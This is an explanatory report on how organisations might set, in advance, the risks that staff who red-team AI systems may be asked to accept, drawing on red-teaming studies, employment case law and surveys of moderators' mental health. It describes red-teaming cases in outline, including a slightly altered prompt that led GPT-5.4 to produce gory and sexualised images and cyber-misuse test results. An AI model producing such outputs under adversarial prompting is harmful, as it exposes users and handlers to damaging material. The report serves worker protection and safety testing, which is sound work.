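# Setting in advance the risks staff may be asked to accept when handling hazardous AI outputs and evaluations

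## What is being decided, and for whom

AI developers, security firms and governments pay people to find out whether AI systems will do dangerous things. Much of this work is red teaming, in which a tester acts as an adversary and tries to make a system produce harmful results. The tester writes an instruction, examines and records the result, and tries again. Some results are hazardous outputs, meaning text, images, code or actions that can harm the person handling them, or other people if they spread. An organisation that asks staff to do this work has to decide how much of the risk it may ask them to accept. Few people have written about how to make that decision for AI testing, so most of the available methods come from older fields that knowingly put workers in some danger, such as radiation work and humanitarian aid.

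Jim Nightingale tests AI systems for Mindgard, a British security firm whose business is red teaming. In 2026 he slightly altered a widely shared prompt that people had been using to get funny pictures from ChatGPT. The altered prompt named no violent or sexual subject, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced gory and sexualised images, including one of a woman on the floor of a dirty room, titled "abandoned in fear and restraint". The images left Nightingale "shaken, and in tears", according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a reprint of a BBC story. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, thought more probing would probably turn up worse. The firm chose not to try because of what had already surfaced, according to Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026).

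So somebody at Mindgard decided how much of this material was enough. The firm may have set limits earlier, but this decision came after Nightingale had seen the images.

### The terms

A hazard is anything in the work that can cause harm; for Nightingale it was the images. Exposure is how much contact a person has with the hazard, measured by time, number of items, severity or kind of access. These measures can give very different results. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results for 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The leading open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) gave a violating answer 44% of the time, and the two best closed models did so less than 1% of the time. If one tester ran the full list on the open-weight model and another ran it on one of the closed models, their exposure would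 be equal when measured by prompts, but the first would have about 810 violating outputs to handle and the second fewer than 19.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place, such as software that blurs every image until the tester chooses to look. An exposure limit is a maximum level of exposure, set before the work starts, that managers may not exceed to meet a deadline. An example, with an invented number, is "no more than twenty unblurred images in a session". The risk statement is the document that records the risks of a role, the limits, the protective measures, the right to refuse and the review dates.

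The organisation decides the most risk it will ask anyone in the role to accept, and each worker decides whether to accept that much, less, or none. One volunteer's willingness to accept more does not justify raising the limit for the role.

The risks fall into four groups. The psychological risks include secondary traumatic stress (trauma symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering or depictions of it) and moral injury (lasting guilt or shame from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's morals). The legal risk is prosecution, since making certain outputs is itself a crime in some places. Indicator's *how to red team an ai tool for safety*, for example, warns testers never to generate a nonconsensual nude of an identifiable person, and to try the tool on synthetic images or pictures of objects instead. The security risk is that outsiders threaten,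 hack or bribe a tester because of what the tester knows or can access. The physical risk arises when someone handles real chemicals or organisms in a laboratory to see whether a model's instructions work.

### Who does the work

Employed red-teamers have the most active contact with hazardous material. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes a tester who takes on the persona of a harasser, trafficker or terrorist, invents a plan such a person might follow, and then judges the output for harm. Some testers first study the groups they will imitate. Exposure therefore starts before the model produces anything, and counting outputs will miss part of it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) calls this work "interactional labor" and distinguishes it from content moderation, in which workers check users' posts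 and mostly observe what others have made.

Data labellers and moderators see less material they invented themselves than red-teamers do, but more material from other sources. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who did moderation, labelling or red teaming. Of the whole group, 61% spent 30 to 40 hours a week reviewing or generating content. The red-teamers' median was 15 hours a week, and their median unbroken stretch was 1.5 hours a day, against 3.5 for the group. There were only nine red-teamers, so their figures are a rough indication at best. The overlap between jobs may matter more when setting limits, since 37% of respondents worked in more than one of the three categories and only four of the nine red-teamers did nothing else. A limit based on job title would not account for someone who labels abuse images in the morning and red-teams in the afternoon.

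Domain experts have a narrower role. Gillespie and colleagues recount that OpenAI asked more than 50 of them to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. For cyber tests, Oathout and colleagues recommend that experts judge whether what an AI agent has built is really dangerous. An expert may see few items, but can recognise a working attack tool in a page of code from which a lay reader might learn nothing usable. The expert then holds an information hazard, meaning knowledge that could enable harm if it spread and that may burden or endanger the person who holds it.

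Contractors can encounter hazardous material in jobs that nobody describes as hazardous. Cox (2026) reported in *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* that contractors rating how well Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, followed instructions were reviewing users' prompts and pictures, including many requests for sexual images. According to Expansión's *Lo que pides a la IA no es privado* (2026), some had not expected such material, and some asked to be warned before disturbing tasks.

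Crowdworkers are even further removed from the organisation that wants the results. Anthropic enlisted several hundred untrained crowdworkers in its early development and told them to "make the AI behave badly", as quoted by Gillespie and colleagues. These workers both provoked and assessed the outputs. Volunteers do similar work at public events. More than 2,000 took part at the DEFCON hacking conference in 2023, where the organisers opened the exercise to novices and even children.

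Government evaluators, such as those at the UK's AI Security Institute, concentrate on misuse evaluations, which test whether a system would help someone cause serious harm with weapons, cyberattacks or child abuse material. Zhang and colleagues recruited participants through technology companies and their vendors, so the hours they report are a poor guide to this group.

In their workshop proposal *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) conjecture that the occupational hazards of red teaming vary widely with the labour arrangement. This is plausible. Employees usually have job security but may be unable to refuse a request. Contractors and crowdworkers have fewer protections, and although they can in principle leave, they would lose the income. An organisation that sets limits only for its employees may leave out many of the people who handle its hazardous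 outputs.

### Why decide beforehand

Red teaming has no natural stopping point. When a tester gets a model to produce something bad, the obvious next question is whether it can produce something worse. Managers have strong commercial and regulatory reasons to finish testing quickly. If nobody has set a limit in advance, a manager with a launch date asks for one more round, and then another, and no single request looks unreasonable. In *AURA*, Zhang and colleagues report that many of the workers they studied felt pressure to work long hours because their employers measured productivity by time worked or volume reviewed. The researchers asked about workload and wellbeing and did not track limits, so it is an inference that such pressure also pushes limits upwards, though it would be surprising if a deadline pushed them down.

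People also find it harder to refuse once they have started. Several participants in the same study had misjudged the job when they took it; one had expected it to be "really easy". Others wanted warnings about the activities, the types of content and the likely effects. By the time people know what the work is like, they may have left another job for it and signed a non-disclosure agreement, and refusing an item may mean handing it to a colleague. One participant also said that growing hardened to harmful content can cloud judgement. If that is common, a tester during a bad week is poorly placed to judge how much more is acceptable, and so is a team leader who has been looking at the same material.

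Nobody can consent to an injury after it has happened. The injured person can forgive the employer, accept compensation or say they would have agreed if asked, but none of these is permission. Prior consent can be limited too, since Nightingale could not have agreed in advance to pictures that nobody had foreseen. But he could have agreed to a kind of work, a degree of severity and a stop rule, which is a condition for halting work that is written down beforehand. The tester would still lack full knowledge, but could decide while the decision can still change what happens.

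### The case against

New models bring hazards that nobody has listed. Mindgard's prompt, for example, contained no topic that a risk assessment organised by topic could have identified. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the UK government's menu of practices for companies building the most capable systems, says that predefined tests of models are unlikely to detect every risk reliably, and suggests that companies also consider unexpected observations and expert forecasts. A list of permitted and forbidden content will go out of date as new hazards appear, and staff may assume that a hazard missing from it is safe.

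A written limit can also become a target. Suppose an organisation allows 15 hours of contact a week. A manager who already tracks hours for productivity may feel entitled to all 15, and assign 7 more hours to a tester who needs only 8 for the job. Nobody appears to have measured this among AI testers, but the conditions for it exist. One of the *AURA* participants complained about being told to view content on days when there was too little to review.

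Stopping a test to protect testers leaves some of the risk with users. When Mindgard stopped investigating the flaw, it did not learn what else the prompt could produce, and someone with worse motives could still find out.

These are good objections to a limit that is narrow, final, or treated as an allowance, but they give much less support to letting managers judge as they go. A manager in the middle of a test has not foreseen the new hazard either, and also has a deadline to meet. It is better to write limits partly in terms of severity and time, which apply to unforeseen content, and to require a pause when something unlisted turns up. To keep limits from becoming targets, an organisation can adopt the ALARP rule ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which requires it to keep reducing risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Under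 that rule, 15 hours is the most anyone may do, and 8 hours is still better.

### Risk to the public is a separate decision

AI developers have already heard much of this argument applied to people other than their staff. In a 2023 document, the UK government described how a company might set "risk thresholds" in advance, levels of risk that it would refuse to exceed. The company would define each threshold by observations specific enough that different observers would agree on whether the model had crossed it. It would also set lower buffer thresholds so that it could act early, commit in advance to extra safeguards at each level, reassess the remaining risk, and prepare to pause if the safeguards were not in place. The document was a voluntary guide and explicitly not government policy.

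Its examples are cyberattacks and fraud, and its thresholds mainly concern the harm a company's systems may do to society. The reasoning carries over to staff, but the thresholds do not, because the two risks can move in opposite directions. More testing makes a model safer for the public but exposes testers to more of its worst output. A developer has reason to test harder when a model comes close to a public threshold, which is also when its outputs may be most dangerous to handle. If the organisation weighed both risks together, the benefit to millions of users would always outweigh the harm to a dozen testers, however much they were exposed. Staff therefore need separate limits. Pendse and colleagues base these on the employer's responsibility to identify occupational hazards and protect workers from them, a responsibility that applies however useful the work is.

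### The order of the task

An organisation first establishes what it legally owes its workers, whatever they agree to, and what nobody may lawfully make or keep. It then estimates the psychological, legal, security and physical risks of each role. Next, it reduces exposure, for example with blurring tools or harmless stand-ins. It sets limits on the remaining risk only after this step, because limits set earlier would permit harm that these measures could have removed. It then writes the limits into the risk statement.

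After the risk has been estimated, managers can tell staff what the work involves and ask whether they will do it. If managers asked sooner, staff would be agreeing to a risk that nobody had estimated. Once work starts, the organisation monitors exposure and harm, halts when a stop rule applies, and revises the limits as models and evidence change. If a revision raises a limit, managers have to ask staff again, because the earlier agreement covered a smaller risk. Finally, someone outside the project checks whether the arrangements work as written.

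## What employers owe staff whatever they agree to

An employer's duty of care is its legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to its workers. The duty applies before anyone signs a risk statement, and signing rarely removes it. No court appears to have ruled on a claim by an AI red-teamer, so the nearest guidance comes from cases brought by teachers, a prosecutor, an aid worker and content moderators. An organisation with testers in several countries has to meet each country's rules, which vary.

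### What an injured worker has to prove

A worker who sues an employer for negligence has to show that the employer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. For psychiatric illness caused by stress at work, the main guidance in England and Wales is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Sutherland v Hatton* (2002), usually called *Hatton*. Two teachers, an administrative assistant and a factory worker had each won damages in a lower court, but the appeal judges found for the employers in three of the four cases.

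For the judges, most such claims depended on whether the employer should have foreseen an injury to this particular employee's health, as distinct from ordinary stress. An employer may usually assume that people can withstand the normal pressures of their job unless it knows of some problem. Signs that should alert it include an unreasonable workload, illness among colleagues doing the same work, uncharacteristic absences, and warnings from the employee or a doctor. Penelope Hatton, a French teacher, lost on this point because her workload matched her colleagues', she had attributed a long absence to her son's illness, and she had not told the school that she was seeing a stress counsellor. Olwen Jones, the administrative assistant, won because she had complained for two years, her personnel officer had admitted it was a gamble to expect one person to do the work of two or three, and her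 manager had diverted the extra help meant for her.

An employer that foresees harm is liable only if the worker can also identify a step it should have taken, given the likelihood and gravity of the harm, the cost and practicability of preventing it, and the reasons for running the risk. The worker must then show that the employer's failure contributed materially to the illness, not just that the job caused it. A tester who falls ill after a month of viewing violent images would have to show that a missing precaution, such as a cap on session length or a welfare check, would probably have made a difference. Where an illness has several causes, the employer normally pays only for its share.

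Two of the court's sixteen propositions fit red teaming badly. The judges refused to treat any occupation as intrinsically dangerous to mental health, although counsel had suggested child protection work and police work at gruesome road accidents as examples. They thought the harm came from the interaction between the person and the job. They also thought that an employer who offered confidential advice, with referral to counselling, was unlikely to be in breach of duty.

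*Hatton* remains influential. The Society of Radiographers' *Resource Handout for Hub Health and Safety Managing stress in the workplace* says that the House of Lords endorsed its principles, although it decided the second teacher's case in his favour on the facts. The Law Gazette's *Occupational stress* reported that the Court of Appeal reaffirmed the step-by-step approach in six appeals in 2005. One of them, *Melville v Home Office*, was decided in favour of a prison officer who had recovered the bodies of prisoners who killed themselves. The Home Office had recognised in its own documents that this work could injure staff, so it could not claim that the injury was unforeseeable. In *Daw v Intel* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that providing a counselling service did not fulfil the employer's duty where only management could relieve an excessive workload, so an English employer of red-teamers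 would be unwise to rely on a helpline.

### When the danger is obvious from the start

Australian judges have gone further in the case of Zagi Kozarov, who became a solicitor in the sexual offences unit of Victoria's Office of Public Prosecutions in June 2009. She met abused children, prepared them for cross-examination and sometimes watched explicit child abuse material. At staff meetings she said the work had made her afraid to leave her own children with other people. By 2011 she had more than 25 files, when the desirable maximum was 20, and her managers gave her another child abuse case over her objections. In August she became dizzy at work and took two weeks' sick leave. When she returned, her manager suggested that she was not coping, and she replied with long, distraught emails. Nobody asked about her welfare. In February 2012 she was diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder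 (PTSD).

In *Kozarov v Victoria* (2022), all seven judges of the High Court of Australia found for Kozarov and restored an award that Mondaq's *Lessons from Kozarov* puts at $435,000. Her lawyers had focused on whether she had shown "evident signs" of illness by August 2011. They took that phrase from *Koehler v Cerebos* (2005), in which the same court held that, without such signs, an employer may assume staff consider themselves able to do the job they agreed to. Chief Justice Kiefel and Justice Keane thought Kozarov did not need to prove such signs. They wrote that some work is "inherently and obviously dangerous to the psychiatric health of the employee", and that the employer must then act without waiting for anyone to show symptoms. They considered the office in breach from her first day.

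The other judges were more cautious about the date of breach, partly because both sides had focused their arguments on August 2011. Justices Gordon and Steward accepted that the duty existed from June 2009 and that the office could have breached parts of it before August 2011. Justice Edelman wrote that the nature of the work required immediate precautions for everyone in the unit. However, Kozarov recovered damages only for the worsening of her illness, not for its onset, because of how her lawyers had framed the claim.

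The trial judge had said that a safe system of work would have included an active health and safety framework, intensive trauma training for managers and staff, welfare checks with an offer of clinical screening for people at heightened risk, and flexible allocation of work, including rotation out of the unit. The state did not contest this. An AI developer could adopt the list with few changes, but staff would have to rotate to work with a different kind of content, since moving someone from red teaming abuse material to labelling it would not help.

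*Kozarov* implies that an organisation which hires people to elicit depictions of torture or child abuse from AI models must protect them from the first session, rather than wait to see who copes. The ruling does not bind courts outside Australia, and even there a defendant could argue that it doesn't apply, because Kozarov dealt with real victims and many red-teamers handle synthetic material. Whether the principle applies also depends on the work a role involves. A chemist who checks whether a model's synthesis instructions would work may face serious legal or physical risks, but the risk to their mental health is much less obvious.

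### Duties under statute

Negligence law mostly compensates people after an injury. Safety statutes apply before one, and governments can enforce them when nobody has sued.

The main US provision is weak on mental harm. The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that cause, or are likely to cause, death or "serious physical harm". That wording plainly covers a toxic chemical in an evaluation laboratory, but it is hard to apply to a tester who develops nightmares after months of reading torture scenes. Workers also cannot sue under the clause. In most states, workers' compensation, a form of no-fault insurance, replaces negligence claims against one's own employer, and many states restrict its cover for purely mental injuries.

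British employers have a broader duty under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires them to ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". The ALARP rule gets its legal force from that phrase. Regulators treat health as including mental health. Breaching the duty is a crime, and if a prosecutor shows that a risk existed, the employer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

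EU Directive 89/391/EEC, which member states carry out through their own laws, makes the employer responsible for safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". It also sets an order for preventing harm. Employers should avoid risks where they can, evaluate those they cannot, and combat them at source. They should replace what is dangerous with something less dangerous, and prefer measures that protect everyone to those that protect one person at a time. Instructions to workers come last. An organisation that gives every tester a therapist without first asking whether anybody needs to look at harmful images has not followed this order.

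ISO 45003, an international guideline published in 2021, adds detail that these laws lack. It covers psychosocial hazards, which are features of work that can damage mental health, such as distressing material or isolation. Organisations that follow it identify, assess and control these hazards through the same management system they use for physical ones. They look for causes in workload, job design and supervision as well as in the individual. The guideline is voluntary, so inspectors cannot fine an employer for ignoring it. A claimant might still cite it to show what a careful employer could have known, though a judge need not agree.

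### Who owes the duty when the work is outsourced

Social media companies outsourced much of their content moderation, and the lawsuits that followed are the best available guide to what AI developers could face.

In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a class action by American moderators who worked for its contractors. The class had about 11,250 members, so the sum came to roughly $4,600 each before legal fees. Every member was to receive at least $1,000, and those with diagnosed conditions could claim more. Facebook admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to changes such as better access to counsellors and tools that muted videos or showed them in black and white. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether Facebook had owed the moderators a duty of care, so the case is better evidence of what a company will pay to end a dispute than of what the law requires.

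The Kenyan claims may establish what employers owe staff regardless of what they agree to, but slowly. Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, provided most of Facebook's moderation for Africa (Hellerstein, 2023, *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*). Former moderators described spending hours on end watching videos of children being molested and women being killed, without enough access to counsellors (Associated Press, 2026, *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers*). Sama has said that it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, sued in 2022, and a group of about 185 followed in 2023. The group is seeking $1.6 billion.

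Meta, Facebook's parent company, argued that Kenyan courts could not hear the claims because it did not operate in the country or employ the moderators directly. Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024, as TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reported, but the court also overturned an order that would have kept the moderators on salary until the case ended. The labour court then postponed rulings due on 12 February 2026, and one petitioner told allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) that the delays were worsening the moderators' psychological harm. In April a report in allAfrica's *Kenya* described an order for a Meta director to attend cross-examination as a ruling "in favour" of the moderators, but the order was not a finding of liability.

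The case was back in court on 19 October (Radio Generation, *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court*, 2026) and was still unresolved in mid-November (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, 2026). Thirty former moderators have brought a separate claim against Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). More than four years after Motaung sued, none of these reports describes a decision on whether either company is liable for the moderators' illnesses.

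Chris Gray, a former moderator in Dublin, sued Facebook's Irish subsidiary and the contractor that employed him in 2019, and others brought similar claims. It is unclear how far those cases had progressed by late 2026. In January 2024, a labour court in Barcelona classified a moderator's psychiatric illness as work-related. The ruling affected the worker's entitlement to benefits but did not establish that Meta had been negligent.

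Outsourcing blurs the duty because it divides control. The contractor usually sets shifts, supervises staff and hires the counsellors. The client chooses the material, the deadline and often the software, so it may have more power to reduce exposure. Meta said its contractors must pay above the industry standard and provide on-site support from trained practitioners, the Associated Press reported. Such a clause assigns the task to the contractor, but the client can't tell from it whether the support exists or helps someone who has to review the next video in thirty seconds.

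Some laws give businesses duties to people they do not employ. Section 3 of the British Act requires a business to protect such people from risks that its activities create, and a 1991 EU directive makes a company that uses agency workers responsible for the conditions in which they work. Neither rule clearly settles what an American AI developer owes red-teamers employed by its contractor in Nairobi. Sama already does related work, having given up moderation and moved towards AI data labelling, and in April 2026 it announced 1,108 redundancies after Meta ended a major contract. A developer that decides what contract staff will see should plan for the possibility that it owes them a duty, put exposure limits in the contract and check that the contractor keeps to them.

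### Whether staff can accept the risk themselves

Red-teamers are often skilled, well informed and keen to do the work, so it seems patronising to tell a security researcher who has read the risk statement that the decision belongs to someone else. Some case law supports this view. *Hatton* quoted an earlier ruling that an employee "is free to decide for herself what risks she will run", and concluded that where dismissal or demotion is the only effective protection, an employer does not breach its duty by letting a willing employee carry on. *Koehler* also gives weight to agreement, because an employer has less reason to expect an injury when a person takes the job without complaint.

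These arguments apply less widely than they seem to. The English judges themselves saw that freedom to choose, taken to its logical conclusion, would excuse the most unsafe practices because staff can always leave. Their rule applies when no reasonable alternatives remain. They wrote that employees in dangerous jobs such as firefighting agree to the inevitable risks but not to those that result from the employer's negligence. If blurring software would have spared a tester most of the images, seeing them unblurred was not an inevitable risk of the job. Agreement also does little to make a harm unforeseeable when the employer described that harm in its briefing.

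English law allows employers to argue that an injured worker voluntarily accepted the risk, but this defence seldom succeeds. In *Smith v Baker* (1891), a labourer kept working although he knew that a crane was swinging stones over his head, and the House of Lords held that knowing of the danger was not the same as agreeing to bear it. Someone who needs the wages is rarely free to object. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 also prevents British employers from using a contract term to exclude liability for personal injury caused by their negligence, including impairment of mental condition. A waiver of that liability in a risk statement would therefore have no effect.

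*Kozarov* is especially relevant to enthusiastic workers. The day before the email dispute, Kozarov had applied for a permanent promotion within the unit, and in one of the emails she called herself "passionate" about its work. Victoria's Court of Appeal inferred that she would have refused to move elsewhere, which would have defeated her claim on causation. The High Court of Australia disagreed. When she said those things, nobody had told her that she had PTSD or that the work was making it worse. A psychiatrist had testified that a large majority of people accept clinical advice once someone has explained their condition and its consequences. Her earlier enthusiasm was therefore poor evidence of what she would have chosen with that information.

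Justice Edelman also considered a worker who understands the danger and still refuses to move to other work. He wrote that an employer does not meet its duty by accepting that refusal where the job carries a high risk of serious physical injury to that employee, and that the same applies to psychiatric injury. He left open whether the office should have forced Kozarov to rotate, and his colleagues did not decide it. His view is hard to reconcile with the English rule on willing employees, but it seems the better guide for hazardous outputs, because an organisation can nearly always offer a tester different prompts, so the choice is seldom between that work and dismissal.

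American judges have disagreed over the same issue in a case involving physical danger. After a killer whale drowned a trainer at SeaWorld in 2010, regulators cited the company under the general duty clause. A federal appeals court upheld the citation in 2014, holding the company responsible for reducing a hazard it could control, however experienced and willing its trainers were. Judge Brett Kavanaugh dissented, objecting that the government was protecting willing participants in a dangerous spectacle from themselves.

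Agreement does matter for residual risk, as the case of Steven Dennis shows. Dennis worked for the Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid organisation, and in June 2012 he joined its secretary general on a visit to the Dadaab refugee camp in Kenya. Attackers killed a driver, shot Dennis in the thigh and held him and three colleagues for four days. Three years later the Oslo District Court found the organisation grossly negligent.

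Hoppe and Williamson (2016), in *Dennis vs Norwegian Refugee Council*, explain that the court did not object to aid work in a dangerous place. The organisation knew that the risk of kidnapping was high, and a visit to a camp raised it further. Managers decided against armed escorts, which their own security staff had recommended. They could have kept the visit quieter, gone to another camp or cancelled. They also did not tell staff about the changed security arrangements in time for them to weigh the new risk and decline. Williamson, a specialist in duty of care, concludes that staff must have the chance to accept residual risk consciously. The case therefore counts against employers that skip consent and those that rely on it instead of taking precautions.

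The judgment is a limited precedent because it came from a trial court applying Norwegian law, and the judges confined it to the facts. In *NRC not to appeal* (2016), the Norwegian Refugee Council's board rejected the finding of gross negligence but accepted the outcome to spare staff another round of litigation. Accounts of the award differ. Hoppe and Williamson give a cumulative figure of about 5.5 million kroner, while Newsinenglish.no reported 4.4 million plus legal fees and court costs. The ruling has still drawn attention well beyond Norway. In *Humanitarians in Court*, Sandvik (2019) treats it as part of a shift in which aid organisations' duty of care is becoming a matter of legal liability.

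A tester's informed agreement can cover the risk that a session will be upsetting even with blurred images and a time limit, but not the harm that those precautions would have prevented. It also cannot make unlawful work lawful, since an employee's consent is not a defence to breaking a criminal law against making certain images. Staff can only accept a risk they could have declined, so the employer must also give them a real way to refuse.

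### Whether a written risk statement helps the other side

A cautious lawyer might advise against writing any of this down. A document that lists trauma as a likely effect of red teaming proves that the employer knew about it, and numerical limits let a claimant show exactly when the employer exceeded them. The worry has a basis in the cases. Kozarov's office adopted a "Vicarious Trauma Policy" in January 2008, seventeen months before she joined. The policy described trauma from such work as "unavoidable" and its effects as potentially cumulative and prolonged, and the judges treated this as proof that the office understood the risk. In the Dennis case, the managers departed from their own security advice, which supported the finding of gross negligence.

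Silence would not have helped much in either case. Justice Edelman thought the office would have owed Kozarov a duty even without the policy, because of the nature and extent of the work. The policy was so damaging because managers had ignored it, a point the Victorian Government Solicitor's Office stressed in its own account of the ruling. Managers were supposed to encourage staff to rotate, but in practice solicitors who wanted to move had to apply for advertised vacancies like anybody else. If managers had followed the policy, it would have been evidence for the defence.

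The law often requires employers to put the risks in writing. British employers with five or more employees must have a written safety policy and record the significant findings of their risk assessments, and the EU directive requires employers to have an assessment of the risks to their workers. Written records also help if a British prosecutor alleges that a company should have done more to protect its red-teamers, because the company must then prove that further measures were not reasonably practicable. That is far easier with a dated note of the options it considered, what each would have cost and why it rejected some of them.

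Written limits create a legal risk for an employer that cannot keep them. If a risk statement allows 15 hours of exposure a week and a manager lets a tester do 22, the tester's lawyer will start with that breach in any claim. Some organisations may respond with vague wording, such as a promise to "monitor wellbeing", which gives the lawyer less to quote but also gives the employer little to use in its defence. It is safer to promise only measures that managers have the time and money to carry out, and to record each time they do.

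## Estimating psychological harm

An employer that must take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm needs some idea of how likely the harm is. This is hard to establish for red-teamers because the largest surveys cover content moderators, and the studies of red-teamers discussed below have either very few participants or no clinical measures. An organisation can still make a rough estimate by describing the exposure a role involves, finding the most similar group that researchers have measured, and using that group's results as a starting range. It can then consider whether the role differs in ways that would raise or lower the risk.

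Besides total hours, the description should record how many days a week a tester sees distressing material, the longest stretch without a break, how severe the material is, and whether it is text, images or video. It should also record whether the tester writes the prompts and can skip items. The same exposure may still affect two testers differently. A red-teamer interviewed by Zhang and colleagues for *AURA* warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about one's own group can have long-term effects.

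### How the work could cause harm

Secondary traumatic stress has much the same symptoms as PTSD, including intrusive thoughts, constant watchfulness and poor sleep. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) explains it through social fear learning, in which people come to fear something by watching it hurt others. Someone who sees a crash at a badly designed junction on television may sensibly start avoiding that junction. A moderator who watches hundreds of assaults may learn fear in the same way but have no particular place to avoid. Fear learned by watching leads to lasting illness less often than direct physical threat does, but it can still lead to PTSD and depression.

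In *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators*, Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2023) interviewed 11 moderators exposed to child sexual abuse material at work and found a range of symptoms. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2025) reports that moderators in this line of research have described avoiding children and having intrusive images triggered by their own sexual behaviour.

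The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual includes repeated exposure through electronic media at work as a possible cause of PTSD. But it refers to details of traumatic events, and an AI-generated image may show something that never happened. A clinician might therefore hesitate to diagnose PTSD in a tester who has every symptom, and an organisation that counts only diagnoses could miss such cases.

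Moral injury comes from what people think their actions reveal about them. A tester who invents a plausible way to groom a child knows that the purpose is protective, but still had to think of it. Zhang and colleagues found that people who were better at red teaming a model could feel worse about having made it produce harmful output. One participant preferred working from a prepared list of prompts because it reassured them that "I didn't come up with this".

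Desensitisation is harder to classify. Repeated exposure weakens the emotional response, which makes the work more bearable, so both the worker and the manager may take it for good adjustment. In *AURA*, one participant reported feeling less empathy and compassion, and another felt hardened and hypersensitive at the same time.

Beliefs can also shift slowly. Researchers call it vicarious trauma when contact with other people's suffering changes how someone sees themselves and the world, usually making them more fearful, cynical and distrustful. Gonzalez and Matias report that these views may persist after people leave the job, and that workers may not notice the change because it is gradual. They also cite a hypothesis that moderators who handle hate speech may move towards the views expressed in it. If so, that would matter for red-teamers who study a group to imitate it, like the *AURA*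 participant who read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there used language.

### What surveys of moderators found

The most quoted figures come from *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (Spence et al., 2024). Spence et al. recruited moderators through professional networks and social media, and encouraged them to share the survey with colleagues. Of the 213 who started, 188 completed the CORE-10, a ten-question measure of distress over the past week. Scores run from 0 to 40. Scores up to 10 count as non-clinical, and scores of 25 or more indicate severe distress.

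In that sample, 34.6% had moderate-to-severe distress, and 47.6% scored 13 or higher, a level associated with clinical depression. On a separate wellbeing scale, 27.4% scored low and 7.7% scored high, compared with about 15% at each end in the general population.

In a later paper on red teaming, Pendse and colleagues cite the same survey as finding that 93.1% of the 188 moderators had moderate to severe distress. The original paper does not support this. It reports that 6.9% of moderators scored in the "healthy" range, so the other 93.1% includes everyone with low or mild distress. Only 53.0% scored above the cut-off that separates clinical from non-clinical samples, so about 40% were neither "healthy" nor in the clinical range. An organisation that used the 93.1% figure in a risk statement would overstate moderate-to-severe distress almost threefold.

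Spence and colleagues also asked how often moderators met something at work that the average person might find upsetting. Those who did so daily scored significantly higher on distress and secondary trauma than those who did so less than monthly. The link was no longer significant once the model included supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work, and feeling bad about taking breaks. The researchers concluded that good working conditions protect people, which may be true, but the model they describe does not test it directly. To show protection, they would need to find that exposure does less damage to people with support than to people without it.

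In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) repeated much of the survey at one company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. About 200 moderators worked there and 160 replied, so the result depends much less on who happened to see a social media post. The respondents were younger than the first group, mostly male and mostly based in Asia. Among them, 24.4% had moderate-to-severe distress and 33.75% scored 13 or more. Their mean score was 10.69, compared with 4.7 in a general population sample of 535 adults.

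The study describes a dose-response effect, meaning that more exposure goes with more harm, but most of the increase seems to come with daily exposure. Moderators who met distressing content daily scored 4.49 points higher than those who met it weekly or monthly, and 4.68 points higher than those who met it less often. The latter two groups therefore differed by only about 0.2 points. Secondary trauma scores followed the same pattern. The estimates are imprecise (the 4.49-point difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 8.38), but they give more reason to worry about a tester who sees graphic material every day than about one who sees it once a fortnight.

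A simpler calculation from the published counts shows the same pattern. Of the 46 moderators with daily exposure, 16 (about 35%) scored in the healthy-to-low range, compared with 75 of the 114 others (about 66%). Even in the daily group, a substantial minority seemed to be coping well when surveyed.

Gauthier and colleagues went beyond general distress and screened for particular conditions. Their first sample was 166 moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, working for contractors linked to a major technology company. On a standard questionnaire, 25.9% scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD. Their second study compared American moderators with data labellers and technical support workers who did not expect to see large amounts of graphic material. Trained interviewers assessed all 45 participants and rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms 1.5 standard deviations more severe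 than the comparison group's. Moderators were also about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder.

This is the best comparison available, because it includes a similar group who were not exposed and does not rely only on questionnaires. It is also very small. The published percentages fit a group of 19 moderators, in which case the American figure of 26.3% for probable PTSD represents five people. The moderators were about twice as likely to have had major depression at some point in their lives. The job may have caused those episodes, or people with a history of depression may have been more likely to take it.

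Gauthier and colleagues argue that exposure alone does not determine who becomes ill. Negative automatic thoughts, ongoing stress and avoidant coping were the most consistent predictors of PTSD and depression, and they still predicted symptoms three months later. Predicting depression from negative thoughts is partly circular, because a thought such as "I am a failure" can be a symptom of depression as well as a cause. People who reported a poorer workplace culture also had more depression, although depressed people may judge their workplace more harshly.

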